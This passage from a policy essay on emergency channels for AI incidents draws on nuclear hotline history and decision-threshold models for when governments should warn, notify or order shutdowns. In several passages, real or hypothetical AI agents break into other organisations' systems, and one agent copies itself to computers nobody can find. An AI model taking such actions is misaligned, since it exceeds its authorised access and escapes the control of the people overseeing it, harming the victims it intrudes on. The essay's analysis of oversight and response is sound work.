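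So the agreement requires very little certainty about the cause, but the possible consequences must be very serious. An officer who sees something strange on radar doesn't have to know what it is or whose it is for the duty to apply. This goes further than the Early Notification Convention, which relies on the country where an accident occurs to report it. Article 5 also lets either side ask the other for information about an unexplained nuclear incident.

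An AI version might require each government to report an unexplained digital failure or intrusion if AI could plausibly have caused it and the other government could mistake it for an attack. The failure in the payments case would meet the first condition at eleven on Friday, but it would meet the second only if it had reached the other country's banks or looked like that country's work.

The 1971 agreement leaves each government to judge the risk for itself, so a government can decide not to notify the other. In November 1979 American warning computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because training data had got into the live system. Officials soon established that no missiles were coming. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter after the mistake became public. It isn't clear that the agreement required the United States to notify the Soviet Union, since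 the computers had detected objects that didn't exist.

It would also be harder to carry out for AI. The two governments owned the nuclear weapons and the radars, but American companies own most of the agents that might set off an American alert. Triolo notes that both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents. California's and New York's laws wouldn't be enough, because they require reports to state offices, and generally only after someone has been hurt.

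### The rocket Russia had been told about

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries weeks earlier through diplomatic channels, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews.

To the Russian radar crews, the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, possibly one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The warning went up the chain of command, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some specialists on Russian nuclear forces doubt that the danger was as great as press accounts suggested. Even so, Norway had given proper notice of the launch, and the radar crews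 hadn't received it.

The AI channel could easily fail in the same way. The dialogue that produced it runs under the trade talks, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. If an American official called a Chinese trade official at 10 a.m. on a Friday in December, it would be 11 p.m. in Beijing. The message would still have to reach the engineers defending a power company, or a military unit deciding whether the country was under attack.

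The two militaries have their own contacts. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished. Progress was slow, and views differed within the American administration. If the civilian and military channels remain unconnected, an alert could arrive in one while officers in the other prepare to retaliate.

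Hotline operators in Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour. An AI drill should go further and count as a success only when the right engineers have received the message and replied. The channel also depends on both sides being willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a telephone link for such incidents.

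### Why a rival might call early, or not at all

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into the control system of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American servers. They can't tell that nobody ordered it, and their government may start preparing a response within hours. An American warning could give them another explanation to check. The warning would be more believable if it arrived before China had traced the intruder, since a later one would sound like an excuse.

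President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline in roughly this way in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. He told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American planes were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet forces might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war.

But a government that reports a failure also tells its rival which of its systems can fail and how quickly it detects failures. The rival may also use the report against it. In his November interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who reported an out-of-control agent would strengthen his case, and might expect tighter chip restrictions in response.

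A government could also lie. It could attack a rival's network and then blame a malfunctioning AI agent, or send a false alert to see what the other side had detected. The receiving government would have to take seriously the possibility that a report was false, especially during an unrelated dispute.

Governments sometimes report embarrassing accidents to rivals. When a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan within about a day. He had less to lose than it might seem, because the Americans watched those waters closely and the Soviet silence after Chernobyl had drawn criticism. Outsiders may be unable to detect a company's runaway AI agent, which makes staying silent more tempting.

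### A notice that accuses no one

One remedy is to agree in advance on a notice that describes what has happened and what is unknown, and leaves out who might be to blame. For example:

> Control systems at several of our power companies stopped responding at 09.40. We don't know why. Possible causes include a faulty update, an intrusion and an AI agent. We are not suggesting that anyone in your country is responsible. Please ask your AI developers to search for the attached credentials and server names. We will write again at 13.00.

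This would have worked reasonably well on 16 July, when Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose it was. If the American government had sent such a notice to China, Chinese developers would presumably have found nothing, because the agents were OpenAI's. Accusing China would have been an embarrassing mistake. The neutral notice would have done little harm, provided the government also sent it to American developers.

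The government sending a notice might also suspect that the incident originated in its own country. In the power company example, American officials could write that they couldn't rule out an agent operating from their territory and were trying to stop it. The two governments could agree that such a statement was not an admission of responsibility. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar provision for companies. That agreement would make the notice easier to send, though politicians could still draw their own conclusions about who was responsible.

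Careful wording does less to address the other reasons governments stay silent. The stolen credentials and server names are the most useful part of the notice and the part a government would least like to give a rival. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could exchange credentials in a scrambled form that a company could compare with its own records but couldn't easily turn back into a password. Scrambling would protect server names less because they are easier to guess.

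The wording does almost nothing to prevent deception and may even help a lying government, because it is hard to prove that the government knew the cause when it wrote "cause unknown". The receiving side should check what it can and keep its defences running. It doesn't have to believe the notice to treat it as a reason to ask questions before retaliating.

Sending the notice to only one country can look like an accusation, however it is worded. A notice would seem much less accusatory if each government regularly sent notices about smaller events and sent the same text to every country that might hold useful records.

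### Countries outside the channel

The channel would exclude all three countries in the payments case unless one of them was the United States or China. If the agent ran on an American model, the excluded countries would have to rely on Washington to know about it and choose to tell them. Australia has already faced a similar problem. According to VOA, it blamed an OpenAI agent for the breach of its health data portal. A US–China channel would not have required anyone to tell the Australian government sooner.

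An incident can also start in a third country. The 1971 agreement requires advance notice of some missile launches by the United States and the Soviet Union, so it did not cover the rocket launched from Norway in 1995. Similarly, an AI agent run by a company in Europe or the Gulf might break into an American bank and appear to be Chinese, or break into a Chinese bank and appear to be American. Washington and Beijing could use their line to share what they knew, but neither would have the company's logs.

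Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, when asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough for global AI governance, said the UN should be the main channel. The UN does not yet have an emergency line for AI. Other countries could copy the bilateral arrangement, as France and Britain did in the 1970s when they signed their own agreements with the Soviet Union on accidental nuclear war. But this approach suits countries with something to offer in return, and most countries have no large AI developer whose logs Washington or Beijing would want.

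A smaller fix would be for the United States and China to pass warnings on to any country where the same agent or software might be running. They may resist, since each will share more if it trusts the other to keep the information private. But they could withhold the name of the government that supplied the information and still forward the technical details a third country needs to search its own systems.

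## How much suspicion is enough to act

A government needs far less evidence to send a neutral notice than to shut down a company's AI model. How much it needs for each step depends on how much harm the step would do if the suspicion were wrong, and how much it would prevent if the suspicion were right. The existing rules for disease, nuclear accidents, cyber incidents and AI all balance these harms in some way.

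### What each set of rules requires

| Rules or proposal | Evidence that starts a response | Does the cause matter? | Who can raise the alarm | First step, and what it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Two yeses out of four, or one case of a listed disease | No; an unknown cause makes a notice more likely | The affected government; WHO can also ask questions | A mostly confidential notice; travel bans may follow |
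| Nuclear notification convention | An actual or likely release that could matter to another state | Only the type of facility or activity | The state responsible for the facility | A notice; embarrassment |
| 1971 US–Soviet agreement | An unexplained event that could risk nuclear war | No | Either government | A message; it may reveal what the sender can detect |
| NIS2, the EU cybersecurity directive | Severe disruption or loss, actual or possible | No | The affected organisation | An early warning; staff time |
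| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A reasonable likelihood that a high-risk system led to a listed harm; after a death, a suspicion | Yes | The provider | A report that may be incomplete; staff time and legal risk |
| California and New York AI laws | Discovery of a critical safety incident or, in New York, a reasonable belief in one | Yes | The developer; the public may also report | A short report; staff time and legal risk |
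| US–China channel | Not published | Not published | Either government | A message; it may reveal a weakness to a rival |
| Truby's proposal | A credible suspicion of AI in an event that risks severe cross-border harm | Suspicion is enough | Not settled | An international alert; possible public alarm |
| *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* | A judgement, even with low confidence, that AI was a causal factor | Yes | Not settled | An alert or a joint response; disruption and lost confidence if mistaken |

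In almost every row, the first step is a message, which the sender can correct later. The health rules and the 1971 agreement allow a report on weak evidence about the cause, which makes sense when a mistaken message does so little harm. The American AI laws mostly don't, because they usually require a report only once harm has occurred. That is defensible in a law meant to hold companies to account, but it works poorly as a warning system.

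The test in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* is a series of questions that starts with a causation gate, so responders drop an incident unless they judge AI to have been a cause. But an incident can pass the gate on a weak suspicion that AI was involved. Responders record whether AI was in the causal chain, and whether their confidence is high, medium or low. If they answer yes with low confidence, the incident moves to the next question while they look for more evidence. If they answer no with low confidence, they have to resolve the doubt first. At eleven on Friday the payments engineers could honestly have given either answer, so the outcome would depend on which one they recorded. When the test's designers tried it on ten real incidents, they discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved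 and the accused already knew some toxicology.

The paper acknowledges that acting on low confidence can cause needless alarm and that delay can let avoidable harm spread. It doesn't give a way to weigh these risks against each other, but there is a fairly simple method.

### A formula for the threshold

Suppose an official is considering a single step, such as notifying other governments about the payments failure. Let p be the probability that the event is an AI emergency. Let C be the cost of taking the step if it isn't one. Let L be the loss that acting now averts if it is one, after subtracting the cost of the step itself. By acting, the official gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. The expected gain is

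pL − (1 − p)C

and this is greater than zero when

p > C / (C + L)

If acting on a false alarm would do as much harm as acting in a real emergency could prevent, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability of an emergency. If acting could prevent 99 times as much harm as a false alarm would do, the threshold is 1%.

Weather forecasters have long used versions of this rule. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. In its example, six villagers each lose an hour's work by running up the hill, worth $60 in total, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. (The paper's formula is C/L, where L is the whole loss before subtracting the cost of responding, but the answer is the same.) He might then be wrong as much as 90% of the time, and the villagers would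 still do better to respond.

L includes only the harm that the step can prevent, which may be much less than the total harm. Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) criticizes Truby for treating panic as the real danger, when the worse problem may be a breakdown that nobody can readily fix. If the payments failure were such a breakdown, a notice would do little for the three countries already affected. It would mostly help protect places where the same agent was still working normally.

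### An invented year of outages

All the figures in this example are invented. A region has 200 large outages a year. AI causes two of them, and both are emergencies. Officials screen every outage with a few quick questions, such as whether an AI system had access to whatever failed. The screen catches 90% of the outages AI caused and wrongly flags 10% of the other 198.

In an average year the screen flags 1.8 AI outages and 19.8 ordinary ones. Only about 8% of the flagged outages are real AI emergencies, because ordinary outages are much more common.

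Suppose that acting early in a real emergency prevents 100 units of harm. A mistaken notice to other governments does 1 unit of harm, so the threshold for sending one is a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. At 8%, officials should send it. A mistaken order to every company in the region to switch off the suspected agent does 20 units of harm, because hospitals and shops also depend on the agent. The threshold for that order is 20/120, or about 17%, so officials should not give it based on the screen alone.

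Over a year, responding to every flagged outage with a notice would avert a loss of 180 and cost about 20. Responding with a shutdown would avert the same loss but cost 396.

The assumption that a notice averts as much loss as a shutdown is generous. If a notice averted a loss of only 5, its threshold would also be about 17%, and the officials should not send it. A notice is therefore worth sending on weak evidence only if its recipients can do something useful, such as search their logs. The shutdown should also be judged by how much more loss it averts than a notice alone. If a notice alone would avert 40 of the 100, a shutdown would avert only another 60, and its threshold would rise to 25%.

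The formula minimises the average loss, but a government may care more about avoiding one terrible year. Such a government could reasonably act below the threshold, much as people buy insurance that costs them money on average. Stephenson (2025), writing about warnings of severe events, derives the variance of the total loss as well as its expected value.

### When it is better to wait

Officials can wait past eleven to decide about the shutdown. Suppose the company can check the agent's logs by noon. The check points to the agent in 90% of the outages that AI caused and in 10% of the others, and its errors are independent of the screen's. Of the year's 21.6 flagged outages, the check would point to the agent in about 1.6 that AI caused and 2 that it didn't. If both the screen and the log check pointed to AI, there would be a 45% chance that AI caused the outage.

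By noon, though, some of the harm has already happened, so a shutdown might avert a loss of only 70. That raises the threshold to 20/90, or about 22%, but 45% is still well above it. Over the year, waiting for the logs and shutting down only the suspicious cases would bring a net gain of about 74, compared with a net loss of 216 from shutting down at eleven every time.

The choice is closer in the payments case if the engineers already see a one-in-three chance that the agent is to blame. Assuming the event is an AI emergency if the agent is to blame, shutting it down at eleven has an expected gain of 20 (a third of 100, minus two-thirds of 20). The gain from waiting depends on how quickly the harm is growing.

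| Loss a shutdown could still avert at noon | Expected gain from acting at eleven | Expected gain from waiting for the logs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 25.7 | Wait |
| 71 | 20 | 20.0 | About equal |
| 50 | 20 | 13.7 | Act at eleven |

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient now and testing first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derive two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and in between, test and act on the result. If a shutdown could still avert 70 at noon, the equivalent thresholds for the agent are about 3% and 33%. An ordinary flagged outage, at 8%, falls between them, so officials should wait for the logs. The payments failure is just above the upper threshold,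 so officials should slightly prefer to act at once.

Officials in a real emergency would face the same choice every hour. Regnier and Harr model hurricane preparation this way in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*. Every six hours, when a new forecast arrives, a decision maker either protects a site or waits. Under their rule, the decision maker protects the site only if the expected loss exceeds the cost of protection by at least the value of waiting. But preparing costs more as the storm approaches, and waiting can also make the response less effective.

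Waiting also helps only if somebody saves the evidence. If officials wait from eleven until noon and a restart wipes the agent's logs at half past eleven, they lose an hour and learn nothing. The easy steps, such as saving the logs, therefore have to come first.

Irreversible harm makes delay more dangerous. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* relies here on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping an option open until better information arrives has value. The paper concludes that responders should start from the worst irreversible harm consistent with the first reports and lower the estimate later. It divides recovery into four questions: whether anyone can halt the process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state, and repair the wider damage to society. Responders can usually tell within hours whether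 the process can be halted, but it may take years to learn whether the damage to society can be repaired.

Waiting an hour for the logs is fairly safe if a payments company can hand its AI agent's job to a human operator within minutes, but not if the agent has copied itself to computers that nobody can find. Shutting the agent down can also do irreversible harm, for example to a patient whose hospital relies on the same agent. Arrow and Fisher's argument about irreversible harm applies in both directions, so a worst-case estimate is a good reason to warn people early but a much weaker reason to shut the agent down.

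### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

In the invented example, other governments would receive about 22 notices a year, about 20 of them false alarms. If officials stopped paying attention as a result, each false notice would do more harm than wasting the time spent reading it.

Most of the research on the effects of false alarms concerns tornadoes in the United States, where about three-quarters of warnings are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false alarm rates. They estimated that where the rate was one standard deviation higher, otherwise similar tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

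Casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings, so for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked residents what they had done, usually within a month of a warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or other precautions. But residents' own impressions of how often false alarms occurred made no difference, and about 65% thought they were very rare. The researchers urge considerable caution about the result.

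In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states across four surveys and found that the actual share of false tornado warnings in a county did not predict whether people took precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had taken precautions. But there may have been too little variation to detect an effect, since about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false.

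Failing to warn people of a real threat also damages trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that both kinds of error reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings. A government therefore can't protect its credibility just by withholding warnings.

False alarms probably do some harm, but people don't simply stop responding. The casualty study is the most worrying because it measures deaths instead of what people remember or intend. It is also the least direct evidence about behaviour, because areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis missed.

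The effect on trust can be added to C. In the invented example, C is 1 for a mistaken notice, and lost attention would have to raise it to about 9 before officials should stop sending notices at 8%. That seems unlikely for a short confidential message but quite possible for a public alert that leads people to empty the cash machines. Tornado studies are an imperfect guide because duty officers would read the AI notices and learn how each one turned out. They might be more forgiving than the public, or they might start passing the notices to a junior colleague.

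One response is to raise the threshold so that people believe the warnings that matter. Roulston and Smith tested this by assuming that people comply less often when warnings are frequently wrong. When protection cost 1% of the possible loss and people were moderately intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it cut the average cost by more than half. But forecasters in that case could often be confident. When confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, conditions that seem closer to those of an AI emergency, a higher threshold saved less than 5%.

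Better screening would help more. Simmons and Sutter found that longer warning times and fewer false alarms affected casualties about equally, and concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives by trading detection against false alarms. If better screening questions cut the share of ordinary outages wrongly flagged from 10% to 4%, the region would send about 8 false notices a year instead of 20. The chance that a flagged outage was real would rise from 8% to 19%.

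Roulston and Smith also prefer forecasts that state a probability, because each user can then weigh it against what they stand to lose. An AI notice could also state one. If the chance of AI involvement were about one in ten, a country whose hospitals all used the agent might only prepare a manual backup, while a country that used it for advertising could switch it off.

### A graded response

The table sets out one possible version, using the same invented units. The particular numbers matter less than the order of the steps.

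| Step | Cost if mistaken | Loss averted | Threshold | Evidence that might meet it | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask companies to save their records | 0.2 | 50 | 0.4% | An AI system had access to whatever failed, or nobody knows | 30 days |
| Notify other governments and ask developers to search their logs | 1 | 100 | 1% | The same, and the harm is severe and may spread abroad | 3 hours, when an update is due |
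| Declare an emergency and warn the public | 10 | 100 | 9% | The harm is growing, and something specific points to AI | 24 hours |
| Order companies in the region to switch off the agent | 20 | 100 | 17% | Logs show that the agent acted just before the failure | 12 hours |
| Suspend the underlying model in several countries | 150 | 100 | 60% | Logs from several companies show the same behaviour, and narrower steps have failed | 6 hours |

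The notice lasts only three hours because the other governments will need an update by then. Among the last three steps, the more disruptive ones expire sooner because the harm they cause grows while the loss they can avert shrinks. If a shutdown could avert a loss of only 20 by Friday evening, its threshold would be 50%. An order that was right at noon could be wrong by evening even if the evidence hadn't changed. WHO's temporary recommendations last three months, which would be far too long to keep a hospital's software off.

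Before renewing a step, officials should have to show that the current evidence meets the threshold. Someone other than the official who gave the original order should decide on the renewal, after hearing from the company whose agent is under suspicion. Countries that depend on the agent also need a say, because an official who orders a shutdown to protect banks at home may not consider the harm to a clinic abroad, and so may act on too little evidence. None of the steps should create new legal powers, since a government could use a weak suspicion as a pretext for claiming them.

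Officials should also announce when an alarm is over. Trainor and colleagues note that American forecasters have no mechanism for telling people that a tornado warning was false, or why. When the researchers asked people to define a false alarm, many brought up blame without prompting. Some thought such warnings were unjustified, while others thought it could be right to issue a warning even if no tornado came.

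Officials could encourage the more forgiving view by explaining in the stand-down notice what they knew when they acted. They might write, "At eleven we could not rule out an AI agent. By two, we had learned from the logs that a faulty update was responsible. Companies can use the agent again." If officials warned the public, they should publish the stand-down as prominently as the warning. If they sent only a confidential notice, they should send the stand-down to the same recipients, and could publish the number of such notices each year.

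### Nobody knows the probabilities in the first hour

One objection is that all of these probabilities would be guesses. At eleven on Friday the engineers might say one in three, but they could as easily say one in ten, and there is no record of similar failures to check against. Their estimate would also cover only the chance that AI was involved. To find p, officials have to multiply it by the chance that the outage will become an emergency. If one in three is right, but there is an even chance that cards will be working again by noon, p is about 17%.

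Under the formula, a bad estimate matters much less for a minor step, such as a notice, than for a drastic one, such as a shutdown. An estimate of 8% could be five times too high and still justify a notice. The threshold for a shutdown is about 17%, so ordering one on an estimate of 25% would be a mistake if the true figure were 16%. Officials can send a notice on a rough guess, but they should distrust an estimate that only just justifies a shutdown.

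The number of real emergencies is a bigger problem. If AI caused one every five years instead of two a year, the same screen would flag about 20 outages a year, and less than 1% of them would be emergencies, which is slightly too few to justify even the notice. None of the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 is known to have been an emergency, so the true rate could be that low. Governments could respond by screening only the largest outages, or by making the notice less work, for instance with a short standard message that needs no reply unless a search finds something.

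Guesses about L are easier to abuse. An official who imagines a loss of 10,000 could justify a shutdown costing 20 at a probability of 0.2%, and a frightened or dishonest official can always imagine a larger loss. Governments should therefore agree on rough values for common kinds of event beforehand, when nobody has a particular company to protect or punish. They could also agree which facts justify which step, as in the table above. The duty officer could then check for a rewritten routing table, for example, without calculating anything.

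### Officials take the blame for some mistakes more than others

The formula weighs harm to society, but officials also think about what will happen to them. Critics attacked WHO for overreacting in 2009 and for waiting too long in 2014, so officials have reason to fear both mistakes. Which one they fear more probably depends on the step. Everyone knows who sent a notice that offends a foreign government, but if nobody sends one, the harm may look like the company's fault.

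Suppose an official overestimates the trouble a mistaken notice would cause by a factor of ten. The official will act as if C were 10 instead of 1, and the threshold will rise from 1% to about 9%. At a probability of 8%, the official will say nothing, although a notice would clearly be worthwhile.

Suppose another official deciding on a shutdown fears an inquiry into a disaster that nobody stopped. If that official gives the loss from such a disaster five times as much weight, the threshold for a shutdown falls from 17% to about 4%. The official would then order a shutdown based on the screen alone, harming hospitals run by other people.

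An early notice and a shutdown need different safeguards. A notice could go out automatically when an outage reaches an agreed size and an AI system had access to the systems that failed, so nobody would have to take personal responsibility for a false alarm. This would suit events like the CrowdStrike outage, when one question to the company would probably have established whether AI was the cause. A shutdown should require a second official's approval and a written estimate of the harm it will do.

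Reviewers should also examine decisions not to act. If they examine only the alarms, officials will learn that it is safer not to raise one. A duty officer who decides against issuing a notice could take two minutes to record what was known and why it wasn't enough. Reviewers could then judge both kinds of decision on the evidence available at the time. Over the years, they could also check whether events that officials had given a one-in-ten chance of being real turned out to be real about one time in ten.
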